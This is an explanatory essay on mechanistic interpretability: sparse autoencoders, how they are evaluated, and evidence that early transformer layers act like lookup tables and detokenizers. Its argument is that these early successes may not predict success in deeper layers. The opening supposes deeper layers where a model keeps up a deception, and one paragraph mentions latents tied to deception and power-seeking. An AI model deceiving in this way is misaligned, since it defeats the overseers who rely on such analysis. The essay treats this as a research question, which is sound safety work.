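# Why early-layer interpretability successes may not predict success in deeper layers

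## What does it mean to decompose a layer, and where were the first successes?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to explain what a neural network computes by decomposing its internal activity into parts that a person can understand. Most of them now work on large language models, which process text through a stack of layers, and they usually decompose one layer at a time. The first layers may be easy to decompose only because they work mostly on the current word and its neighbours, so a part found there can often be named after the word that activates it. Deeper layers, where a model would have to plan ahead or keep up a deception, may not work this way. If they don't, success in the first layers is poor evidence about the layers that matter most for safety.

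### What a layer does

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (whole words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It first looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers called the token embedding. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The layers, or blocks, then update these vectors one after another.

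Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, so that the vector at "bank" can pick up something from "river" six words back. The MLP sublayer (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately, without looking at any other position. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the combined effect as a plain sum, which for one position in one layer comes to

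$$h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + a + f$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the vector that enters the layer, $a$ is the output of attention and $f$ is the output of the MLP.

Each sublayer adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into next-token probabilities.

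Researchers usually number layers from 0, so layer 0 is the first block after the token embedding. One workable convention counts roughly the first 30% of a model's layers as early, the next 45% as middle and the last 25% as late.

### Why neurons are the wrong pieces

Decomposing an MLP neuron by neuron mostly fails, although it is the obvious approach because each neuron computes a single number from the incoming vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a very small transformer, describes one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A monosemantic unit responds to only one kind of thing.

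The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It assumes that a model represents each feature, meaning a property of the input or of the coming output, as a direction in the space of activations. A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it can hold many more that are almost perpendicular. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the hypothesis that networks use these almost-perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, because a feature that is present also registers faintly along every direction that overlaps with its own. This interference stays low as long as few features are present at once. For example, Arabic and Korean seldom appear in the same passage, so they can share neurons without much confusion.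 In the small Anthropic model, the neuron that best matched Arabic script did respond to a mixture of non-English languages.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model without superposition but gave up. Even without superposition, training tends to produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally likely features, A to D. Only one feature is present at a time, and each determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the token with certainty when the neuron is on, but must split its probability evenly among three tokens when it is off, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for A or B, the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens either way, for a lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training reduces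 the loss, so it favors the polysemantic neuron. Researchers therefore train the model as usual and look for feature directions afterwards.

### Sparse autoencoders

Their main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network that rebuilds a layer's activations out of a few items from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version in three lines. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$:

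$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

A decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

And training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The $W$s are matrices and the $b$s are constant offsets, all of them learned. ReLU sets every negative number to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and each latent owns one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in the activation space. So $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of directions, with the latents as the weights. (Many papers call the latents "features". It is safer to keep the words apart, since whether a latent matches any feature of the model is the very thing in dispute.)

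The loss is the sum of two competing terms, the squared error of the copy and the total activity of all the latents multiplied by $\lambda$. The second term drives most latents to zero on any given token. If $\lambda$ were zero, the SAE could use thousands of latents at once, and the copy would be excellent but no easier to interpret than the original. A very high $\lambda$ would leave almost no latents active and make the copy poor.

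An SAE can lower its sparsity penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking its latents and lengthening the decoder columns to match. To prevent this, Templeton and colleagues multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder column. Gao and colleagues instead remove the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents on each token, a method they call TopK.

The training loss doesn't measure whether the latents are meaningful or how the model uses the activations. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE using a single latent per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each its own dictionary entry, but would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee an understandable dictionary, so researchers have to check for that separately, using several measures.

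### Measuring a decomposition

Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* is a public page of test results for one SAE. Google DeepMind trained this SAE on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, halfway through the small open model's 26 layers.

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. This SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 80, so fewer than one in 200 latents is active on a typical token.

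The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, is the squared error of the copy divided by the squared error of a lazy alternative that always predicts the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

A perfect copy has an FVU of 0, and always predicting the mean gives an FVU of 1. Neuronpedia lists an explained variance of 0.75 for the Gemma SAE, so its FVU is about 0.25, which means the copy misses about a quarter of the variance in the layer's activations.

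Delta loss is an attempt to measure how much the rest of the model depends on the missing quarter. The experimenter runs the model on ordinary text, replaces the real activations at layer 12 with the SAE's copy, runs the remaining layers as usual, and records how much the next-token loss rises. (The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.) Gemma's loss on the test text is 2.94 with the real activations and 3.05 with the SAE's copy, so the delta loss is 0.11. This means that the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability than before, on a geometric average.

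The page also reports the result as a score of 0.99, or in the usual phrase "99% of loss recovered". That figure needs a third measurement, the loss when the experimenter ablates the layer, which here means wiping out the activations without putting anything in their place. For Gemma it is 12.44. The score is then

$$\frac{12.44 - 3.05}{12.44 - 2.94} = \frac{9.39}{9.50} \approx 0.99$$

The 99% sounds close to perfect because it is measured against the 9.50 increase in loss from ablation. The residual stream carries everything that the embedding and all the earlier layers have written, so ablating it at layer 12 leaves the later layers with no information about the text. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and guessing uniformly among them gives a loss of $\ln 256{,}000 \approx 12.45$. The ablated Gemma's loss is the same to within rounding. The 99% therefore compares the SAE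 with uniform guessing, and only a very bad SAE would score poorly. An SAE that did ten times the damage, with a delta loss of 1.1, would cut the average probability of the right token to a third and still "recover" 88%.

Gao and colleagues made this objection about their own results. Their largest SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by the same measure. They preferred to ask how much compute it would take to train a model from scratch to match GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in, and the answer was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Most people would draw rather different conclusions about the SAE from these two figures.

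The baseline also depends on where the SAE sits, which makes percentages from different studies hard to compare. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% in their small transformer, but that is a percentage of the MLP's contribution alone. They decomposed only the MLP, and when it is ablated, the embedding and the attention output still reach the end of the model. The 79% therefore doesn't show that their SAE was worse than the Gemma one. Raw delta loss is less misleading than these percentages.

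All of this concerns the copy, not whether a person could make sense of the latents. To judge that, the field relies heavily on the automated interpretability score. A language model is given examples of text on which a latent fires and writes a short explanation. A language model is then given the explanation, without the examples, and predicts where the latent will fire in new text. The score is some measure of how well the predictions match the true activations. Bricken and colleagues, who adapted the method from Bills and colleagues (2023), used Claude for both steps, asked for predictions on 540 tokens per latent, and computed the rank correlation with the true activations.

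Other versions of the test use an easier question, so their scores need careful interpretation. The Gemma SAE scored 0.83. According to Neuronpedia's listed settings, the test covered 1,000 latents with 14 passages each, 10 of them picked at random. A random passage usually doesn't activate a given latent, so a judge who always answered "inactive" would be right on roughly 10 of the 14 passages. If the score is plain accuracy, the baseline is therefore about 0.71 rather than zero, which makes 0.83 less impressive.

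Gao and colleagues raise the different problem of explanations that are too broad. They cite a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on the word stop" scores highly under the method of Bills and colleagues, because the score depends mostly on whether an explanation covers the cases where the latent fires, and hardly at all on whether it also covers cases where the latent doesn't fire. This problem gets worse as latents become sparser and more specific.

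### The layers behind the founding results

Three studies persuaded much of the field that SAEs work on language models, and they took their activations from very different depths.

| Study | Model and site | Depth | Latents | Quality of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | One-layer transformer, MLP activations | Layer 0 of 1 | 4,096 in the main run | 79% of the MLP's loss reduction recovered |
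| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, residual stream | Halfway (middle); layer count unpublished | About 1, 4 and 34 million | FVU of at most 0.35, with L0 under 300 |
| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-4, residual stream | Five-sixths of the way (late); layer count unpublished | 16 million | 98.2% recovered; equal to a model with 10% of the pretraining compute |

The one-layer result is the one that fits the worry that early successes may not predict success in deeper layers. Its best-known latent fires on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron behaved like that. One author, working blind, scored a sample of latents and neurons for how well an explanation held up. The median latent scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted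 as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the annotator could not even form a hypothesis.

These are good results, but to a large extent they are about tokens and the kind of text around them. Bricken and colleagues found latents for "the" in mathematical prose and for the opening bracket in HTML, and one of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different settings. As a control, they shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Apart from single-token latents, what the SAE found made little sense, and they reasonably concluded that training had put more structure into the original activations than token statistics alone could supply. But many single-token latents still appeared, so an SAE can evidently find them in a network that has learned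 nothing.

The one-layer model's only layer is both its first and its last, though, so it doesn't fit neatly under "early layers". In a deep model, the many later blocks can work out the prediction after the first block, but here the only MLP has to write directly to the output. Every latent found in the model could therefore also be interpreted by its effect on the output. For example, the Arabic latent responds to Arabic script and also raises the probability of more Arabic script. The model is therefore similar to the bottom of a large transformer in what it receives, but to the top of one in what it has to produce.

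The later two studies provide even less evidence about early layers, which the researchers deliberately avoided. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work on, and partly to limit what they call cross-layer superposition, in which several layers jointly represent one feature. They chose the middle of the model because they expected it to contain "interesting, abstract features", and they found such features there. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to both the name and pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. Others fired on the same concept in several languages, or on both insecure code and prose about insecure code. A few related to deception and power-seeking, but Templeton and colleagues cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying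 are different things.

The OpenAI team used a deeper layer, reasoning that layers near the end should contain many features if they come before the model shifts to producing the next token. For GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model, they used layer 8 of 12.

By mid-2024, researchers had already decomposed a middle layer of one leading model and a late layer of another. But these results couldn't show whether decomposition gets harder with depth. Each of the headline SAEs came from a single depth in a single model, and the model, site, dictionary size and measure of success all changed from one study to the next.

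### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who voice the worry may mean that early layers are easier to decompose, that results from early layers fail to predict results from deeper ones, or that researchers, companies or governments have in fact relied on such a prediction. One of these claims can be true without the others. For instance, if difficulty rose steadily with depth, early layers would be easier to decompose, but researchers could still extrapolate accurately from them to deeper layers.

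Elhage and colleagues, writing two years before the one-layer SAE, came closest to an early claim that deeper layers are harder to interpret. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the stream therefore has 100 times as many neurons before it as it has dimensions, and it must carry information from them to 100 times as many neurons after it. Elhage and colleagues called such vectors "bottleneck activations" and expected them to be "unusually challenging to interpret", though they based this on counts rather than measurements. Their argument also implies that difficulty should peak in the middle layers and fall in the late ones, where few neurons remain to read from the stream. Detokenization is a separate reason to expect early layers to be easy. It joins word pieces and neighbouring tokens into representations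 of whole words and phrases, which should leave latents that are simple to name.

The researchers who produced the shallow results were the first to doubt that they would predict deep ones. Bricken and colleagues noted that in a one-layer model the latents affect the output scores almost linearly. This made their analysis easy, but it also made features more likely to be linear directions, so their findings were potentially "less likely to generalize to multilayer models". They were reassured that others, including Cunningham and colleagues, had already found interpretable latents in a six-layer model. Templeton and colleagues raised the question again at the start of the Sonnet paper, asking whether "more fundamental differences in how large models operate" might defeat the method. In its public announcement of that paper, Anthropic called this the "scientific risk" and wrote that "the proof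 is in the pudding", declaring the question answered.

The one-layer study implied that an SAE on a large model would find many latents that a person can name, and the millions of latents found in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet are strong confirmation. The Sonnet results left open whether the method could account for most of what a deep layer does. The SAE's reconstruction missed up to 35% of the variance in the layer's activations, and some 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The Sonnet paper, "Scaling Monosemanticity", also says that its set of features is incomplete and that it has no rigorous way to tell whether the features capture the model's computations.

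The clearest case of someone relying on the prediction is *decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic's October 2023 announcement of the one-layer result. After the decomposition of a single MLP layer of 512 neurons, the announcement described the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models as "engineering rather than science". The paper itself made the milder claim that a large part of the field's agenda would now depend on an engineering and scaling problem. This optimism was understandable. Chris Olah, a co-author of both Anthropic papers, recalled in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a year earlier the most important open problem would have been superposition, which the new method seemed to solve. The paper also cited the six-layer work and the team's own preliminary results on larger models, so the optimism was not based only on the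 one-layer result.

Critics have complained of inflated hopes without linking them to layer depth. In May 2024, Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper wrote that the Sonnet paper was full of brilliant experiments but fell short of expectations, and that he had begun to suspect "safety washing". His complaint is about a middle-layer result, so if hopes were too high there, shallow layers were not the only cause.

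Overstatement was much cruder outside the field. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that "recent advancements" had resolved the black-box problem in AI. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the book website If Anyone Builds It, Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, later conceded that it was untrue. The firm never specified which advancements it meant, so the episode is poor evidence that early-layer results in particular misled anyone in government. The best evidence that those results led to overstatement is still Anthropic's sentence about engineering, which the same team tested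 on a middle layer within eight months.

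## How close are the earliest layers to a lookup table?

In one kind of transformer, the first MLP is exactly a lookup table. The comparison is looser in the rest of the first few layers, but it still explains much of what researchers have found there. A table is easy to decompose because it has a limited number of rows.

### The exact case

In the usual design, the MLP reads a vector that attention has already changed. Some models instead run the two sublayers side by side on the same input. One example is Pythia, a family of open models that researchers often study. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the report on an earlier model with this parallel design, gives a formula that amounts to

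$$h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}_1(h_{\text{in}})) + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}_2(h_{\text{in}}))$$

where LN is layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size before a sublayer reads it. At layer 0, $h_{\text{in}}$ is just the token embedding. In Pythia it doesn't even contain the token's position, because these models use rotary encoding, which brings in position only inside attention. The output of the first MLP therefore depends on the current token and nothing else.

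*Transformer tricks* (Graef, 2024) proposes computing the first MLP's output and the inputs to attention once for every token in the vocabulary, and storing the results in place of the weights. Pythia-6.9B, for which the paper lists a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens, would then read 16,384 stored numbers for each token instead of about 185 million weights, and its total size would grow by 6%. Its predictions would stay the same, because the stored numbers are what the weights would have produced.

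An SAE can take the same shortcut. Call the MLP's outputs $y_1, \dots, y_V$, one for each of the $V$ tokens, and build a dictionary with one latent per token. Latent $i$ should fire on token $i$ and on no other, so it needs weights $w_i$ and an offset $b_i$ for which

$$w_i \cdot y_i + b_i = c_i > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_i \cdot y_j + b_i \le 0 \ \text{ for every } j \ne i$$

ReLU then sets every latent except the $i$-th to zero. If the decoder column for latent $i$ is $y_i / c_i$, the copy is

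$$\hat{y} = c_i \cdot \frac{y_i}{c_i} = y_i$$

So at this one site, 50,000 latents are enough to give every possible output its own entry and reconstruct it perfectly, with an L0 of 1 and an FVU of 0. Gao and colleagues had imagined an infinitely wide SAE that gives each vector its own entry.

The construction works only if a linear threshold can separate $y_i$ from all the other outputs, which requires $y_i$ to be a corner (an extreme point) of the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For example, if three outputs lie at 0, 1 and 2 along a line, any threshold that fires for the middle one also fires for at least one of its neighbours.

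The same condition matters at the other end of a language model, where a linear readout has to pick out one word. *Stolen Probability* (2020) proves that a word whose vector lies inside the convex shape can never be the model's single most probable word. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) indicates that this is a minor problem, and the effect starts to fade once the vectors have around 200 dimensions. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) helps explain why, by showing that points drawn at random from a ball in a high-dimensional space are very probably all corners. Pythia-6.9B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions but aren't random, so this result makes the condition plausible for the MLP's outputs without proving it.

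For a transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, the proviso holds almost automatically. Layer normalization places all the inputs on a sphere, apart from a fixed stretch and shift, and *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) gives a sphere's points as a basic example of extreme points. So any two tokens with different normalized embeddings can have separate latents.

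Training may not find the one-latent-per-token dictionary. An SAE with fewer latents than there are tokens in the vocabulary can't learn it, and a wider one may learn something else. But the solution exists, and the sparsity penalty favors it, so an SAE could score very well at this site even if its dictionary is only a list of the vocabulary.

### Two tokens instead of one

The number of possible inputs grows rapidly once a layer combines tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 gives $50{,}000^2$, or 2.5 billion, possible pairs. The largest dictionary in the Claude 3 Sonnet study had about 34 million latents, or one for every 74 pairs. With three tokens there are 125 trillion possibilities. A model can ignore most of these sequences because they never occur in real text, but giving every input its own latent is no longer practical.

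A dictionary can avoid needing a latent for every pair if the layer only adds together separate information about the two tokens. Suppose the vector for the pair $(u, v)$ is $a_u + b_v$. Then 50,000 latents for the previous token and 50,000 for the current one could reconstruct all 2.5 billion vectors with two latents active at a time, again provided that thresholds can pick out the right latents.

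What a sum cannot express is a fact about the combination. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan are basketball players, and a model should know this without concluding that anyone called Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan is one too. Let $s$ be any linear score for "plays basketball". If the vectors are sums, then

$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

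because both sides add up the same four names. No threshold can have both players above it and both invented names below it. To get this right, the model needs a nonlinear step that responds to the pair as a pair.

Low reconstruction error at layer 0 is very weak evidence that an SAE can handle steps that compute something new from a combination of tokens. Pythia's first MLP performs no such steps because it receives information about only one token at a time. Where attention has only added one token's information to another's, an SAE can reconstruct the result well with one latent for "Michael" and another for "Jordan", without representing the basketball player.

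### Detokenization

Real models have to combine tokens early because tokenizers often split a word or name into pieces that mean little separately. For example, "Libertarian" may reach the model as "Liber" and "tarian". Putting such pieces back together is called detokenization.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose four stages of inference in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, starting with detokenization. In the second stage, feature engineering, the model builds more abstract features from context. In the third, prediction ensembling, many components jointly promote candidate next tokens. In the last, residual sharpening, the final layers remove features that would only add noise to the prediction. They stress that the boundaries are fuzzy and that stages can overlap.

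In their main experiment, Lad and colleagues removed one layer at a time, or swapped two neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. They report that the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy after such changes to the middle layers. Removing or swapping the first layer, however, made the models spread their probability over many tokens and become useless. The researchers concluded that the first layer is more "an extension of the embedding" than a normal layer, especially in Pythia, where the first MLP depends only on the current token.

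The ablation alone is weak support for that conclusion. In Pythia, swapping the last two layers was similarly catastrophic, and the last layer isn't a lookup table. Heavy damage shows that the rest of the model depends on a layer, but not what kind of computation the layer performs. The paper's attention measurements are more relevant. Heads in the early layers give a larger share of their attention to the previous five tokens than later heads do, as one would expect if early layers are assembling words.

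Single-token lookup also continues well past the first layer. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of open models from Meta. They found neurons that fire if and only if the current token belongs to a small group, usually variants of one word such as "school", "School" and "schools". The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 of these neurons, which together cover over 10,000 tokens. No layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, and each layer covers mostly tokens that the layers below it do not. More than 80% of these neurons also write a vector that points away from the token that triggered them, so the model seems to erase the current word as it moves towards predicting the next.

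Voita and colleagues found such specialization only in the first half of the network. They suggested that shallow patterns are few enough for a large model to reserve neurons for them, whereas fine-grained meanings are too numerous. This possible explanation, which they did not test, is close to the worry that early-layer interpretability successes may not predict success in deeper layers.

How attention finds the right pieces is partly visible in the weights. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked on the first attention sublayer of GPT-2, at layer 0 of 12, without running the model on any text. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and the scores determine how much the head copies from where. Kamoda and colleagues split the score algebraically into six terms. One depends only on which two tokens are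 involved:

$$T^{ee}_{i,j} = \frac{e_i \, W^{QK} \, e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \, \sigma_j}$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings of the current and the earlier token, $W^{QK}$ is the head's matrix for comparing them, and the $\sigma$s come from layer normalization. Computing this term for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary shows which earlier tokens score highest for each head. When the current token is "tarian", "Liber" scores highest for head 4. When it is "Jackson", the top-scoring tokens for head 7 include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

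They then used AUROC to measure how well each head's term picks out tokens that belong together. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Head 7 scored 0.88 and head 11 scored 0.81, while several other heads scored below 0.5, so particular heads do the detokenization. The terms that depend only on position push attention towards nearby tokens, whatever those tokens are. Together, these terms explain why the first layer attends to tokens that are both close and related, but not what the model does with those tokens once it has combined them.

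### Two steps in the Word Factory

To study that next step, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took 8,933 English words that are normally single tokens in Llama 2 7B and also fed each one in as two pieces. They measured how well the split word matched the intact one using canonicity, the cosine similarity at layer 30 of 32 between the vector at the split word's last piece and the intact word's vector. Canonicity was 0.91 for "po" + "or" but only 0.48 for "err" + "or", although both end in the same piece.

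Canonicity measures the model's internal vectors, but it also tracks behavior. The model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth.

Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to find the components responsible. They copied one component's output from a successful run into a failed one and checked how far the failed run moved towards the successful word. They chose pairs of words that differed in only one piece.

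| Pairs of words | Attention output patched, layer 1 | MLP output patched, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Different first piece, same last piece ("po-or", "err-or") | Closes 53% of the gap | Closes less than attention does |
| Same first piece, different last piece ("fo-lder", "fo-od") | Closes 1% of the gap | Closes 53% of the gap |

When the first piece differs between runs, attention carries the difference, because only attention can bring information from earlier positions to the last one. When the first piece is the same, attention's output is nearly the same in both runs, and the MLP's output distinguishes success from failure. So attention first passes on a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP then combines it with the piece at the current position.

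Both steps happen mainly at layer 1, the second layer of the model. The attention signal comes largely from three heads and is very faint, with a cosine similarity of 0.053 to the embedding of the intact word. It is also fairly specific to split words. For ordinary sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same patch closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on a comparable measure.

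Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labor in all twelve models they tested, which came from eight families. Detokenization took up the first 6–30% of the layers. Models with rotary encoding needed one to five layers, and models that add a learned position vector to the embedding, as GPT-2 does, needed five to ten. Words split into more pieces also took more layers. In Llama 2, two-piece words were mostly assembled by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6.

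A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, can even detect in the early layers whether the assembly has worked. At Llama 2's layer 2, the probe's AUROC was 0.94 for words alone and 0.97 for words in ordinary sentences. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because Busigin and Pinter tested it on the best and worst fifths and left out the ambiguous 60% in between. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in context.

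Busigin and Pinter argue that the layer 1 MLP does not retrieve a stored entry for each word, because canonicity changed smoothly when they multiplied the MLP's output by different factors. This inference seems too strong. They scaled the MLP's output, not its input, and a vector retrieved from a table can also be scaled gradually, so a lookup table could easily produce a smooth curve too.

More important here, the study covers only words that have their own token, because other words have no single-token version to compare with. It therefore leaves out names, rare words and technical terms, which depend most on detokenization.

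### A readable table with unreadable workings

*Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, studied how the 32-layer Pythia 2.8B gets from an athlete's name to the athlete's sport. The team reduced the relevant part of the model to five MLPs, in layers 2 to 6. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 move the first name to the surname's position, and the MLPs receive the two names as a sum. After layer 6, a linear readout gives basketball, baseball or American football. On a filtered set of two-token names, this reduced model was right 86% of the time.

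In terms of inputs and outputs, this is a lookup table. A person can write down its rows, each pairing a name with a sport. The team also wanted to know how the weights implement the table, but they considered themselves to have "mostly failed at the ambitious version of this goal".

They tested two explanations. Under the simpler one, single-step detokenization, individual neurons detect certain combinations of first name and surname and write out every fact the model has stored about those people. No neuron would depend on the results of an earlier MLP, and the same neurons would matter for every fact about a given person. Neither prediction held. Cutting the connections between the MLPs did considerable damage. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly unrelated to those that mattered for another.

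A third test used the arithmetic of the four names. For a neuron that responds to the combination of "Michael" and "Jordan", its activation on the full name should exceed what the separate parts explain:

$$E(A \wedge B) - E(\neg A \wedge B) - E(A \wedge \neg B) + E(\neg A \wedge \neg B)$$

Here $A$ means that the first name is Michael, $B$ means that the surname is Jordan, and $E$ is the average activation over the names that fit. The quantity is zero for a plain sum and positive for a true AND. The team measured how much of the total effect of this kind on the model's answer came from neurons that computed the AND themselves and passed it straight on. The median share was only about 23%. Much of the combining had evidently happened in earlier neurons, and later neurons built on the result.

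Their other explanation was "hash and lookup". The first MLPs would scramble each name into a vector unlike any other name's, even one that shares a first name or surname, and the later MLPs would then match the scrambled vectors to sports. In its pure form, this predicts that a probe could not read the sport from the vectors until the lookup begins. But a probe did better than chance from the start, with about 50% accuracy on the summed names, where guessing would give 33%, and it improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The MLPs did largely break up the additive structure of the names, so there may be some truth in a weaker version, but the team found it very hard to test.

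One neuron, at layer 5, did prove interpretable. It separates baseball players from other athletes with an AUROC of 0.89, and ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But even this neuron seemed to have other functions, since on Wikipedia text it also fired on "External" in "External Links".

These results are evidence that researchers have not solved the early layers. At least for facts like these, researchers can interpret the early MLPs' outputs but not the process that produces them. An SAE addresses only the outputs. If it finds a "plays baseball" latent after layer 6, it shows what the table contains but not how the five MLPs compute it. That may be acceptable for memorized facts, since no general rule connects Tim Duncan's name to basketball. For a computation that does follow a rule, the interesting part would be how the MLPs compute it, which the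 SAE leaves unexplained.

### What happens when a model gets a real table

If ordinary models use their early layers for lookup, a model with an actual table should be able to use those layers for something else. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company DeepSeek and Peking University, tests roughly this with a module called Engram, which uses the last two and the last three tokens to fetch stored vectors from a very large table. The table doesn't have a row for every possible sequence, so a hash function assigns each sequence to a row. Unrelated sequences sometimes share a row, and the module uses several hash functions to limit the resulting confusion.

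A fetched vector does not depend on the wider context. Engram therefore compares it with the model's current vector to compute a gate between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the fetched vector to add. In the trained model, the gate's value rises at the end of fixed phrases and names such as "By the way" and "Alexander the Great".

Cheng and colleagues compared two 27-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models (in which each token uses only a few of many alternative MLPs), one with Engram and one without. Both used the same compute per token and the same training data. When the researchers converted the vector after each layer directly into a next-token prediction, the Engram model's early predictions were closer to its final ones than the ordinary model's were to its own, and the difference was largest in the early blocks. The representations at layer 5 of the 30-layer Engram model most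 resembled those at about layer 12 of the ordinary model. The researchers concluded that Engram's table spares the early layers from rebuilding static knowledge and in effect makes the network deeper.

They illustrate this with an older analysis of how a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". At layers 1 and 2, the vector at "Wales" stands for the country. By layer 4 it stands for a royal title, and at layer 6 it stands for Diana. A table indexed by the last few tokens could supply much of this information in one step.

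The jump from layer 5 to layer 12 probably exaggerates the general effect, because Cheng and colleagues measured it at the last token of named entities, where a phrase table should help most. The overall improvement in loss was small, from 1.634 to 1.622. Accuracy rose more on some reasoning benchmarks than on trivia, with a gain of 5.0 points on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 1.9 on TriviaQA. This is consistent with the table freeing layers for other work, but doesn't prove it.

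Even a literal lookup table at the bottom of a transformer works better with a little context. Cheng and colleagues tried a single Engram module at each depth in turn in a smaller, 12-layer model. The module worked best at the second layer, and results got worse as it moved deeper. The first layer was worse than the second, apparently because the gate needs one round of attention to determine whether a stored phrase fits the context.

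Finally, they switched the table off in the trained 27-billion-parameter model. The model kept 29–44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. The model had never run without its table, so some of the drop may come from the sudden change itself, but the drop was still much larger for factual knowledge.

At least one attempt to use the idea has failed. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two language models, built by a single researcher, with a similar memory in their early layers. The gates on this memory closed during training, and deleting the larger model's memory, which had 1.77 billion parameters, changed the loss by less than 0.001. Most of the models' layers use Mamba-2, an alternative to attention that includes a step for blending the last four tokens, which may have made a phrase table redundant. Vollmer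 also discovered that the intended optimizer had never run, and warns that every conclusion about the architecture depends on this. The result shows that a model won't necessarily use a table it has, but it is weak evidence about what ordinary transformers do in their first layers.

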